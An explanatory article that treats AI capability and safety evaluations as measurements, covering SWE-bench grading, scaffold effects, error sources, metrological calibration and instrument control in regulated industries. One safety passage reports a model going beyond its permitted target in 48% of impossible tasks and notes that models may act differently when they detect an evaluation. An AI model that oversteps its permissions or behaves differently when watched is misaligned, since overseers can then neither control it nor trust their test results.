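# Calibration and control of the instruments that measure AI capabilities and safety

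## How an AI evaluation turns behaviour into a score

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of tasks, records what it does and applies a rule that turns the record into a score. Developers, governments and independent testers use evaluations to compare models, track progress and judge whether a model is dangerous. A benchmark is a reusable set of tasks with its scoring rule, and each task in it is a test item.

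An evaluation is a measurement. The quantity the evaluator wants to determine, such as the share of real programming faults a model can repair, is called the measurand. The evaluation instrument is everything that turns the model's behaviour into a score: tasks, prompts, software, marking and the final arithmetic. Laboratories calibrate their instruments by establishing how the readings relate to reference values. They also control them by recording which version is in use, following a written procedure and correcting errors.

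In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* stated that evaluation results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. A score that understates a model's capabilities can therefore lead a company to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while one that overstates them can hold back a harmless model. The same post estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

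### One task, from bug report to percentage

Django is a Python toolkit for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported a small fault in how it checks new usernames. Django compares each one with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepts a name that ends with an invisible line break. Grosse suggested replacing the markers at both ends of the pattern, `^` and `$`, with `\A` and `\Z`. Django's developers changed only the `$` to `\Z`.

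Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned repairs of this sort into a benchmark in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 Python projects. They kept those that resolved a reported issue and included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 items. Software engineers later reviewed 1,699 of these for OpenAI, which published 500 of them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The username fault is one of the 500.

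The research organisation Epoch AI runs this benchmark on new models and documents each step in *SWE-bench Verified*. The task text is the bug report, which comes with Django's code from before the repair. Epoch AI puts the report in a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt also lists the available tools and the budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It includes an instruction not to change the tests, because Epoch AI grades with the project's original tests. A model that renamed a function and changed the tests to match would fail, even if its code were sound.

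A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, an evaluator needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Epoch AI's standard scaffold is a simple loop. The model issues one command, such as a search for the file that holds the username pattern, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model issues the next. The commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Epoch AI gives its sandbox no network access and deletes all project history later than the bug report, because that history contains the human-written fix.

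The model usually runs on someone else's computers. The evaluator reaches it through an endpoint, which is a particular provider's service for supplying the model, with particular settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instabilities at the provider as the biggest source of evaluation errors. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers. At one of them, the setting for how much the model should reason did not arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

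The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, runs them, and collects and scores the results. It also keeps a transcript, which records every command, output and reply in an attempt. Writers use these terms loosely, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, calls the scaffold an "agent harness".

When the model has finished, a grader decides whether its work passes. A grader can be a program, a person or another language model; here it is a program that runs two groups of tests on the changed code. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. For the username task, one could submit a name that ends in a line break and check that Django refuses it. Grosse's pattern and the developers' pattern would both pass, because the test depends only on behaviour. Tests in the second group check that nothing else has broken. The model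 never sees the tests, and it gets credit for the item only if its code passes all of them.

A model passes or fails each item, and its score is the percentage it passes. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 items because they do not run reliably on its machines, so each of the remaining 484 is worth about 0.2 percentage points, and a model that passes 387 of them scores 80.0%. Epoch AI says the omission could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and gives the example of GPT-5 Mini, whose score shifted by 0.1 points.

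Models vary from run to run, so evaluators often give a model several attempts, or trials, at each item. They must then also choose how to combine the results, a choice that averaging hides. A model that solves an item three times in four will succeed at least once in three trials 98% of the time, but it will succeed in all three only 42% of the time. An evaluator who reports either figure has to state which rule produced it.

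The last step is the published claim. The procedure supports the claim that a model "resolves 80% of SWE-bench Verified", but not that it "can do a software engineer's work", and there is evidence against inferring the second from the first. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, people who look after the projects in question, to review patches written by models, and found that many patches that passed the benchmark would not be merged (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The username task illustrates another weakness, which is that a model may pass an item from memory. OpenAI found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identifier, could reproduce details of the report and the new pattern down to the line numbers.

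### Where the instrument ends and the object begins

An evaluator can tell the instrument from the thing measured by asking which parts could be replaced without changing what the claim is about. If the claim is about a model, the scaffold belongs to the instrument, because the evaluator can swap it and still be testing the same model. If the claim is about an agent product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, swapping the scaffold would produce a different product, so the scaffold is part of the thing measured.

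| Part | In the username task | Claim about a bare model | Claim about an agent product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | a fixed version of the trained model | object | object |
| Task text and code | Grosse's report; Django before the repair | instrument | instrument |
| Prompt | Epoch AI's instructions | instrument | instrument, except for the product's built-in prompt |
| Scaffold | loop with command line and editing tools | instrument | object |
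| Endpoint | provider and settings | instrument | object, if the product comes with it |
| Sandbox | container without network access | instrument | instrument |
| Grader and averaging | hidden tests; percentage of 484 items | instrument | instrument |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity conditions of the evaluated system, such as its name, version and architecture, from its operational context, which covers the means of access, settings, tools and computing budget. It lists both under the evaluated subject. That is a sensible rule for what to report, but it doesn't determine whether a scaffold is part of the system or its context, which depends on the claim being made.

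Changing only the scaffold can shift a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by more than the best published score rose in half a year. Epoch AI found that the change made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to OpenAI, the best published score rose by six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before February 2026.

The gap was even wider on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them harnesses, though they differ mainly in what a scaffold does. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, and the best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations,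 and the best score with it was 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter runs reached 96.7%.

OpenAI had already argued for these settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning, so a test without it doesn't measure what users get. ARC Prize replies in effect that only a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions.

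OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs confirm that the effect is real. A shared interface is not quite neutral either, because discarding reasoning most hurts a model whose training relied on keeping it. The two set-ups measure different things, and ARC Prize now reports both results with separate labels.

### Capability and safety measurements

A capability measurement determines what a system can do, while a safety measurement determines how it behaves when it could do harm, or how well its safeguards hold. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "propensity evaluation" for tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

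The two differ in what a result proves. If a model repairs the username fault unaided and not from memory, it can repair such faults. If it fails, the cause may be a clumsy prompt or a missing tool rather than a lack of ability. Evaluators therefore practise capability elicitation, which means trying different prompts, settings and tools to bring out as much of the model's ability as their question requires.

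Good behaviour in a safety measurement is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A single overstep would prove that Astra sometimes oversteps, but finding none doesn't prove that it never does. The International Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation, whether or not they mention it. The 48% also applies to Sol without its production safeguards. Testing Sol with them on would have measured the protected product, and the figure could have been lower.

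### Three sources of error

Even if the model stays the same, its score can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong, the configuration has changed, or someone did not follow the procedure.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, clearly shows how a reference answer can be wrong. The bug report is a request for diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers who made the original repair added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name, which the bug report doesn't mention. OpenAI points out that many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error. Repeating the test won't expose the mistake, because the grader runs as designed every time.

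A change in configuration can change a score even when the tasks and tests stay the same. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six different allowances of computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest allowance. Up to three times the specified resources, fewer runs crashed, but the gain in success rate was within the noise because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the model could install large packages and run heavy test suites, and it solved tasks it could not solve before. Each score is correct for its own configuration, but it is a mistake to compare them as though only the models differed. Epoch AI had the same problem when it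 upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Scores improved markedly, so it gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

According to the International Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes evaluators make is adjusting prompts on the same items they use for the final score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items, whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries ten prompts and reports the best score. Chance alone spreads the ten scores around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest will be close to 58% on average. On fresh items, the winning prompt would score 50% on average.

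Careless reporting can also obscure how a score was produced. ARC Prize had labelled its test conditions, but the technology site TNW compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without noting that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes the omission.

When a provider answers a request with an error message, the evaluator has to decide whether the item counts as failed. In its comparison of providers, Epoch AI allowed up to three retries and then scored a failure, because it wanted to compare the providers' reliability. For the scores on its public site, it clears such errors first, except in pathological cases. An evaluator can't tell from a lower score alone whether the configuration changed because the provider started refusing more requests, or the procedure lapsed because someone forgot to clear the errors.

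The remedies differ, however. If the test was faulty, an evaluator who kept the model's outputs can grade them again with a corrected test. If the configuration changed, the evaluator needs to run the model again. If tuning inflated the score, the evaluator needs items that nobody has used for tuning.

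## What calibration means, and whether a benchmark can be calibrated

Laboratories calibrate an instrument to establish how its readings relate to a value that people have reason to accept as correct. Repairing an evaluation removes an error that somebody has noticed, but does not establish that relation for its scores.

The standard definition of calibration comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) defines it as an operation in two steps. The first step establishes, under specified conditions, a relation between the known values that measurement standards provide and the instrument's indications (what it shows), with the uncertainties of both. The second step uses that relation to obtain a measurement result from an indication.

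### The two steps on a thermometer

Suppose a laboratory puts a thermometer into three baths and knows their temperatures from a better thermometer. At 0.0 °C the thermometer shows 0.4, at 50.0 °C it shows 50.9, and at 100.0 °C it shows 101.4. All three points fit the formula

indication = 0.4 + 1.01 × temperature,

which completes the first step. For the second, the laboratory turns the formula round:

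temperature = (indication − 0.4) / 1.01.

When the thermometer later shows 38.8 °C, the result is 38.0 °C. If the standard uncertainty is 0.03 °C for the bath temperatures and 0.04 °C for the indication, and there are no other sources of uncertainty, the result has a standard uncertainty of about √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 °C.

JCGM notes that people often treat the first step alone as calibration. A nurse who knows about the three baths but still writes down 38.8 °C gains nothing from them. Likewise, an evaluator gains nothing from finding that a grader agrees with experts on 90% of answers if they then publish the grader's raw pass rate.

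### Calibration and its neighbours

The first five meanings in the table follow JCGM. The sixth, construct validity, comes from psychological testing.

| Term | Meaning | Thermometer | Coding evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | relating indications to reference values, and using the relation to obtain results | the formula that turns 38.8 into 38.0 | relating a grader's verdicts to experts' verdicts, and correcting the pass rate |
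| Adjustment | changing the instrument so that it gives prescribed indications for given values | moving the scale until it shows 0.0 in the ice bath | rewriting a grader's prompt until its verdicts match the experts' |
| Verification | objective evidence that something meets specified requirements | checking that no error exceeds 1 °C | checking that the developers' own repair passes the hidden tests |
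| Validation | verification where the requirements are adequate for an intended use | showing that errors of up to 1 °C are harmless in a greenhouse | showing that pass rates predict which patches maintainers would accept |
| Metrological traceability | a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations from a result to a reference, each adding to the uncertainty | the chain from the greenhouse to a national standard | available for elapsed time, rarely for a score |
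| Construct validity | how well a test captures the abstract attribute it is meant to measure | seldom in doubt | whether repairing Python faults reflects skill in software engineering |

An instrument can fail verification and still be well calibrated. The thermometer above is off by 1.4 °C in boiling water, so it fails a 1 °C limit, but anyone who applies the formula gets good results from it.

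An instrument needs calibration before an adjustment, to show how far off it is, and usually again afterwards. The second calibration is easy to forget with a grader. Once an evaluator has rewritten the grader's prompt to fit the experts' verdicts on 100 answers, agreement on those answers is no longer good evidence of how the grader performs, so the evaluator needs to test it on fresh ones. Epoch AI's scaffold upgrade replaced one instrument with another. It was not an adjustment in this sense, because there were no known values to adjust towards.

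Validation applies to a particular use. In JCGM's example, a laboratory has to validate a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water again before using it on human serum. Similarly, a coding benchmark may be good enough for ranking models by how often their patches pass a project's tests. But METR found that maintainers would reject many passing patches, so the benchmark needs separate validation before it is used to predict whether maintainers would accept a model's work.

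"Traceability" can also mean the recorded history of a sample, a document or an instrument, a usage JCGM warns against. A log of the exact model, prompt and harness gives a score that kind of history, but the score has metrological traceability only if the chain consists of calibrations. Even full metrological traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that nobody made a mistake.

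Of the properties related to calibration, construct validity (whether a test measures the intended concept) benefits least from it. A well-calibrated tape measure accurately measures the circumference of a head but is useless as a test of intelligence. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) find that AI benchmarks and audits often have weak construct validity, and they name deception and power-seeking as concepts that are hard to capture. They also find weaknesses in internal validity, when a result reflects habits of test-taking rather than the capability, and in external validity, when a result doesn't carry over to real use.

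The same document applies "verification" and "validation" to the AI system itself. Verification gives grounds for believing that the system meets its specification, and validation ensures that the specification and the system meet people's needs. The phrase "verified system" therefore doesn't imply that anyone has checked the test.

Official terminology is not yet settled. In August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered AI 200-2. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and NIST's first request for comment concerned the definitions of these four terms and other AI measurement terms. The comment period ended on October 6. Earlier in the year, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had asked which further terms in benchmark evaluation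 it should define or the field should standardise. NIST's *Metrology Center*, an online catalogue, lists benchmarks such as ARC-AGI under "measurement method", with a notice that inclusion is not endorsement or validation.

### Other uses of the word in AI

In statistics, a forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A language model that states its confidence can be tested the same way. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 are right, it is overconfident. When the model is what the evaluator is testing, this kind of calibration is a property of the object being measured, not of the instrument. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing any answers, if it guesses at yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence. Stated confidence can itself be calibrated as an instrument is, by using the observed frequencies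 as reference values and reading every later "90%" as 75%.

Test designers use the word for estimating how difficult each question is. In the simplest version of item response theory, a family of statistical models for exams, the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ stands for the test-taker's ability and b for the item's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Item calibration means estimating every b from the answers of many test-takers. Nothing outside the test enters the calculation. Adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves all predictions unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. And if every item rewarded memorised answers, the method would still produce tidy difficulties, for a scale of memorisation.

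People who build graders often say that they have calibrated one when they have compared its verdicts with human verdicts. Suppose a language model and an expert each pass 90 of 100 answers, and they give the same verdict on 90 of them. Cohen's kappa, one of the agreement measures in NIST's catalogue, subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here the observed agreement p_o is 0.90 and the chance agreement p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. Gwet's AC1, another measure in the catalogue, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the same verdicts. Neither figure is a calibration in JCGM's sense. For the first step, the evaluator needs to know how often the grader passes answers that the expert fails and fails answers that the expert passes, and has to treat the expert's verdicts as reference values with their own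 uncertainty. The second step would be to use this information to correct the pass rate.

### The argument that nobody can calibrate a benchmark

According to JCGM, measurement presupposes a calibrated measuring system. If nobody can calibrate a benchmark, then a benchmark score is not a measurement in the strict sense, however carefully an evaluator runs the test. A sceptic can argue as follows:

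1. Calibration needs a reference value obtained independently of the instrument.
2. No such value exists for a capability such as reasoning.
3. Therefore a benchmark cannot be calibrated.

The first premise looks safe, because a thermometer compared only with itself will always agree with itself. The sceptic can support the second by pointing out that what evaluators know about a model's reasoning comes from more tests of the same kind. Two reasoning benchmarks may agree because both measure reasoning accurately, or because models can score well on both by using the same shortcut.

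#### Hardness and the first premise

The Rockwell C test for steel shows that "independently of the instrument" is ambiguous. A machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a light force, adds a heavy force, removes the heavy force and measures how much deeper the cone now sits. The hardness is 100 minus that depth in units of 0.002 mm, so a cone that ends up 0.113 mm deeper gives a value of 43.5. JCGM classes this as an ordinal quantity, which means that samples can be ranked by it but differences and ratios between values have no physical meaning. A conventional procedure defines the quantity, so there is no truer Rockwell hardness for a better method to find.

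Engineers still calibrate hardness machines. A standards laboratory measures a steel block using the Rockwell procedure, with tight control of the forces, the cone and the timing, and certifies the block's hardness value. A factory then tests the block on its own machine. If the certified value is 43.5 and the machine shows 44.3, then 44.3 on the factory's machine corresponds to 43.5 on the reference machine, at least near that point of the scale. JCGM explicitly allows a measurement procedure to be the starting reference for a sequence of calibrations. The reference value can depend on the Rockwell procedure as long as it is independent of the factory's machine.

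An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement. The measurand would be the share of 484 named items that a model passes under a written procedure, and a fixed set of model weights would replace the steel block. If a reference laboratory obtained 60% for those weights and a second laboratory obtained 52%, a gap too wide for chance, something in the second laboratory's set-up would have to differ from the first's.

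The second laboratory would have trouble using this comparison to correct its other scores. A hardness machine that reads 0.8 too high on the block will read about 0.8 too high on a similar piece of steel, but a fault in a harness can lower one model's score by many points and leave another's unchanged. In Epoch AI's tests, a change of scaffold also affected some models more than others. The 8 points missing from the reference model's score are therefore a poor guide to how many are missing from a new model's. Such a comparison can verify that a set-up reproduces a known result, but it gives much weaker support for the second step of calibration, correcting the score of a model that nobody has run on the reference set-up.

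The sceptic can also fairly object that a score defined by its procedure only describes that procedure, while the public wants to know about reasoning. Rockwell numbers are useful because engineers have separately learnt how they relate to wear and strength, which is a matter of validation. Benchmark scores need the same validation, however well laboratories agree on them.

Loose definitions also limit precision. JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a measurand's definition "definitional uncertainty", and describes it as the smallest uncertainty achievable in practice. "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" doesn't specify the harness, so it covers both of ARC Prize's widely separated results. Naming the harness will narrow that gap, which more runs can't do. Nobody has defined "reasoning ability" in enough detail even to estimate the size of the gap.

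#### References for parts and for narrow capabilities

The second premise does not hold for every part of an evaluation, though it is plausible for reasoning in general. A grader has references whenever someone can establish the correct answers independently, for instance by proof or by a panel of experts. Metrology institutes similarly test software on data with known results. Clocks and electricity meters have references too. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) assigns the hardware of an AI system to ordinary metrology, with traceability to the units of the International System (SI). Calibrating these parts does not calibrate the whole evaluation, however, because even with a faultless grader and an exact clock, the tasks may be a poor sample of the work that the claim is about.

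Some narrow capabilities have a reference as well, although an expensive one. Take the share of a model's patches that a project's maintainers would merge. An evaluator can ask maintainers to review a sample, as METR did, and relate their decisions to the results of the automatic tests. Suppose they would accept 50% of the patches that pass and 10% of those that fail. For a model that passes 80% of the items, the estimate is then

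0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Both steps of calibration are present, and the reference value comes from maintainers' judgments rather than from the tests. Maintainers disagree with one another, but a reference value can be uncertain as long as the uncertainty is stated. A more serious weakness is that the two percentages come from particular models. If developers train a later model heavily on passing tests, maintainers may accept far fewer of its passing patches, and the evaluator will have to ask maintainers to review patches again.

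METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of skilled people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. These working times are in a physical unit, and the clock behind them can be traceable to the second, but they describe how long tasks take people and don't give capability itself a physical unit. The model may need five minutes for a two-hour task, or may never complete it. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve of the same shape as the item response curve above, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, and reads off the point of 50% success.

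This improves on item calibration by anchoring the difficulty scale to something outside the models' own answers, although different people take different times over the same task. It still provides no independent value of a model's horizon to compare with METR's result. Measuring the horizon in hours also doesn't make it a ratio scale of ability, so a model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon.

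The sceptic's conclusion that a benchmark cannot be calibrated holds only for some benchmarks. Nobody can currently calibrate a benchmark as a measure of reasoning in general, because nobody has defined reasoning precisely enough to say what a reference value would measure. For a narrow capability with an expensive reference method, the main obstacles are the cost and how soon the result goes out of date.

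### The case for a measurement science of AI

Song and colleagues present metrology as an open research area for AI risk assessment. In their view, current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Better measurement would make comparisons between systems more reliable and reduce the need for large safety margins. If a developer has to add safeguards at a score of 50% but trusts its scores only to within 15 points, it may have to act from 35%. With an uncertainty of 5 points, it could wait until 45%.

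Perrier proposes a more ambitious approach, a formal theory of what the numbers mean. It separates an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement outcome, such as the capability someone infers from it, and requires an explicit statistical model to get from one to the other. It also classifies numbers by type of scale. A leaderboard is ordinal, so it shows which model is ahead but not by how much. An ability estimate from item response theory would form an interval scale, on which differences can be compared but the zero is arbitrary. Energy consumption has a true zero, so it forms a ratio scale.

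The type of scale affects how fast models seem to improve. On items of difficulty 0, the formula above gives models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 scores of 50%, 73% and 88%. The steps in ability are equal, but the first raises the score by 23 points and the second by 15, so someone who looked only at the percentages would conclude that progress had slowed.

Models may not have a consistent ranking to put on a scale. Suppose models A, B and C finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three tasks. An average score would still give each model a number, but it would hide this cycle. Perrier lists such orderings among the obstacles to the theory and concedes that a single linear scale for capability might not exist.

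The most obvious objection is that ordinary statistics and good experimental practice could be enough for evaluators. Perrier raises it and answers that research groups with their own unvalidated metrics can't compare results or build on one another's work. That answer supports common procedures more clearly than it supports a formal theory. ARC Prize needed only separate labels to distinguish its two results for Astra, and no theory of scales would have exposed the faulty tests for the pylint task. The theory is more useful against mistakes that careful procedure doesn't prevent, such as treating equal differences in score as equal differences in ability.

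Other objections concern the thing measured. Traditional measurement relies on a property staying fairly stable during measurement, but Perrier notes that AI systems can change through further training. Fixing the weights largely removes this difficulty, though a company's hosted service may not offer fixed weights. Outsiders often see only a proprietary system's outputs and must infer everything else from its behaviour. Song and colleagues warn that insurers' methods for quantifying risk work well for risks with a price in money but can miss those that arise when several risks interact.

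Perrier's extended abstract outlines a programme and gives tentative examples. The benefits it lists are reasons to try the programme. The strongest evidence for it would be a capability scale on which separate laboratories, using different tasks, placed the same models at the same points within their stated uncertainties.

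## What regulated industries require of measuring equipment and software

Regulated industries control their measuring equipment without a general theory of measurement. A nuclear plant can show which torque wrench tightened a bolt, when someone last checked the wrench, and what staff did if the wrench failed the check. AI evaluators could keep similar records about their instruments.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018) restates it clause by clause. Medical device makers follow ISO 13485, which covers instruments in clause *7.6 Control of monitoring and measuring equipment*. The clause became part of the US device rules on 2 February 2026, when a regulation incorporating the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 took effect, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Quality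 Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026).

US nuclear plants are subject to Appendix B of the federal regulation 10 CFR 50. In the eCFR, the official online code, Criterion XII of the appendix is a single sentence calling for instruments to be "properly controlled, calibrated, and adjusted at specified periods". The engineering standard NQA-1 gives the detail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts its 2017, 2019 and 2022 editions, with exceptions, as meeting Appendix B. A comparison of NQA-1 editions on the website of EFCOG, a group of US energy contractors, sets out the standard's Requirement 12 on measuring equipment.

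The three sets of rules have six duties largely in common.

| Duty | ISO/IEC 17025 | ISO 13485, clause 7.6 | US nuclear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identification | serial number or similar, plus software version | identification that reveals calibration status | a link from each instrument to its uses (NQA-1) |
| Calibration at set intervals | a calibration programme, adjusted as necessary | at specified intervals or before use | at specified periods (Criterion XII), and whenever accuracy is in doubt (NQA-1) |
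| Visible status | label or code | the same identification | tag or label (NQA-1) |
| Protection from unauthorised adjustment | practicable measures against unintended adjustments | safeguards against adjustments that would invalidate results | a general duty of control, with no specific clause in Requirement 12 |
| Records | calibrations, adjustments, damage and repairs | results of calibration and verification | calibration status, reports and certificates (NQA-1) |
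| Review of earlier results after a failure | examine the effect of the defect | assess and record whether previous results are valid | evaluate results back to at least the last acceptable calibration (NQA-1) |

Clause 7.10 of ISO/IEC 17025, *Nonconforming Work*, also covers work that departs from the laboratory's procedures or from its agreement with the customer. The laboratory must decide beforehand who is responsible for handling such work and when to halt or repeat work.

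The duties don't cover every instrument. NQA-1 exempts ordinary rulers and tape measures if they are accurate enough for the job. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guideline to Good Practices for Control and Calibration* (1993) leaves out equipment for preliminary checks if nobody uses the data to accept or reject anything. An AI developer could similarly exempt quick experiments from the controls it applies to the evaluations behind a release decision, as long as it doesn't later use results from those experiments in the decision.

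### A torque wrench out of tolerance

A torque wrench tightens a bolt with a chosen turning force, measured in newton metres (N·m). Suppose a plant has one with a tolerance of ±4%. Following the Department of Energy's guideline, staff etch the number TW-014 on it and attach a sticker with the calibration date, the expiry date and the badge number of the person who calibrated it. They keep it in a store that is locked whenever the people in charge are away. Anyone who takes it out enters the job in the wrench's usage record.

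The wrench passed its calibration in December. In June, a technician tests it again on a reference device accurate to ±1%. Both NQA-1 and the guideline call for a reference at least four times as accurate as the instrument, or a justification if that isn't possible. The technician records the readings before adjusting the wrench, because an adjustment would destroy the evidence of how far off it had been.

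| Setting | Torque applied | Error | Jobs since December | Permitted torque | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 N·m | 40.8 N·m | +2% | 12 bolts | 36–44 N·m | wrench within tolerance |
| 80 N·m | 84.0 N·m | +5% | 8 bolts | 72–88 N·m | wrench out of tolerance, bolts acceptable |
| 120 N·m | 129.6 N·m | +8% | 6 bolts | 112–128 N·m | wrench out of tolerance, bolts too tight |

Allowing for the reference device's error, the torque on the eight bolts was at most about 84.8 N·m, which is still permitted, and the torque on the six bolts was at least 128.3 N·m, which is still too high.

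The technician puts a "rejected" sticker on the wrench and stores it away from the equipment that is ready for use. The supervisor then fills in the guideline's Gross Error Report, which lists acceptable reasons for taking no action. Two of these reasons are that nobody used the affected range and that the error did not push any job outside its permitted limits. The second reason applies to the eight bolts at 80 N·m, but the six bolts at 120 N·m go on a list for retest or rework. After repair, the wrench needs to be calibrated again before anyone uses it, and it needs a new usage record.

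The review has to cover the whole period since December because nobody knows when the wrench became inaccurate. If that happened in May, bolts tightened in January may be fine. NQA-1 calls for the same review when an instrument is lost, because nobody can check whether a missing instrument was accurate.

A real review can be short if the usage record is good. In 2009 a torque screwdriver at Southwest Research Institute in Texas failed at numerous points across its range (*Nonconformance Report*, 2009). Staff had not used it since its last calibration, so no experimental results were affected. It had already needed several repairs, and they scrapped it. Management approved the decision six days after the report.

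The calibration interval limits how much work a failure can put in doubt. Quality Magazine gives the example of a torque screwdriver that has a recommended interval of 12 months but starts to slip after 1,000 hours of use. A busy production line reaches 1,000 hours in less than six months, so for that tool hours of use are a better guide than the calendar.

An AI evaluation usually can't be traced to a national standard the way a wrench can, but ISO 13485 and ISO/IEC 17025 both allow for this. Under ISO 13485, a manufacturer without a suitable standard records the basis it used for calibration or verification. ISO/IEC 17025 accepts reference procedures that are clearly described and suitably compared, like the Rockwell procedure for hardness.

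The four-to-one ratio would be harder for an evaluator to meet. Suppose the evaluator wants a grader's pass rate to be right within 4 percentage points and checks it against experts. The error in that check can then be at most 1 point. Even if the experts never make a mistake, estimating a pass rate near 80% with a standard error of 1 point takes 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² = 1,600 answers. An evaluator who can have experts grade only 200 gets a standard error of 2.8 points, and should write down why that is good enough.

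### Software as measuring equipment

ISO/IEC 17025 lists software and reference data as equipment. A laboratory that follows the standard would therefore have to control any harness or answer key that can influence its results in the same way as a balance or a thermometer.

A faulty release of a harness affects more work than a single worn wrench, because everyone who installed it has the same fault. But a software fault often has an exact starting date. If the developers' change history shows that the fault arrived in version 2.3, and every score is recorded with its version number, evaluators only need to review scores from version 2.3 onwards. Without version numbers, they have to review everything, like the plant with the worn wrench.

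Clause 7.6 of ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate how they apply measuring software. They must do this before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software or its application, with effort proportionate to the risk. The 2016 edition aligned these requirements with those for process-control and quality-management software, according to BSI's *Expert Commentary on BS EN ISO 13485:2016*.

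FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in September 2025, describes how to judge the assurance effort needed for software used in production and quality systems, but not for software inside the medical device. A manufacturer first identifies what each software function is for, then asks whether its failure could foreseeably compromise safety. If so, the process risk is high and the manufacturer tests more rigorously, for instance with scripted tests that fix every step and expected result in advance. For other functions, a tester can explore the software freely and try inputs that seem likely to break it. Later controls in the process can reduce the effort needed. The manufacturer records the intended use, the risk, the tests, any problems and the conclusion.

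An evaluator could likewise treat each function of a harness separately. The code that decides whether a model has passed a dangerous-capability test should have scripted tests, while a page that plots old scores for the team may need only half an hour of unscripted manual testing.

### Tool qualification in cars and aircraft

Car and aircraft engineers use software tools to write, translate and test other software. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that engineers can rely on it for a particular use. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers tool qualification in part 8.

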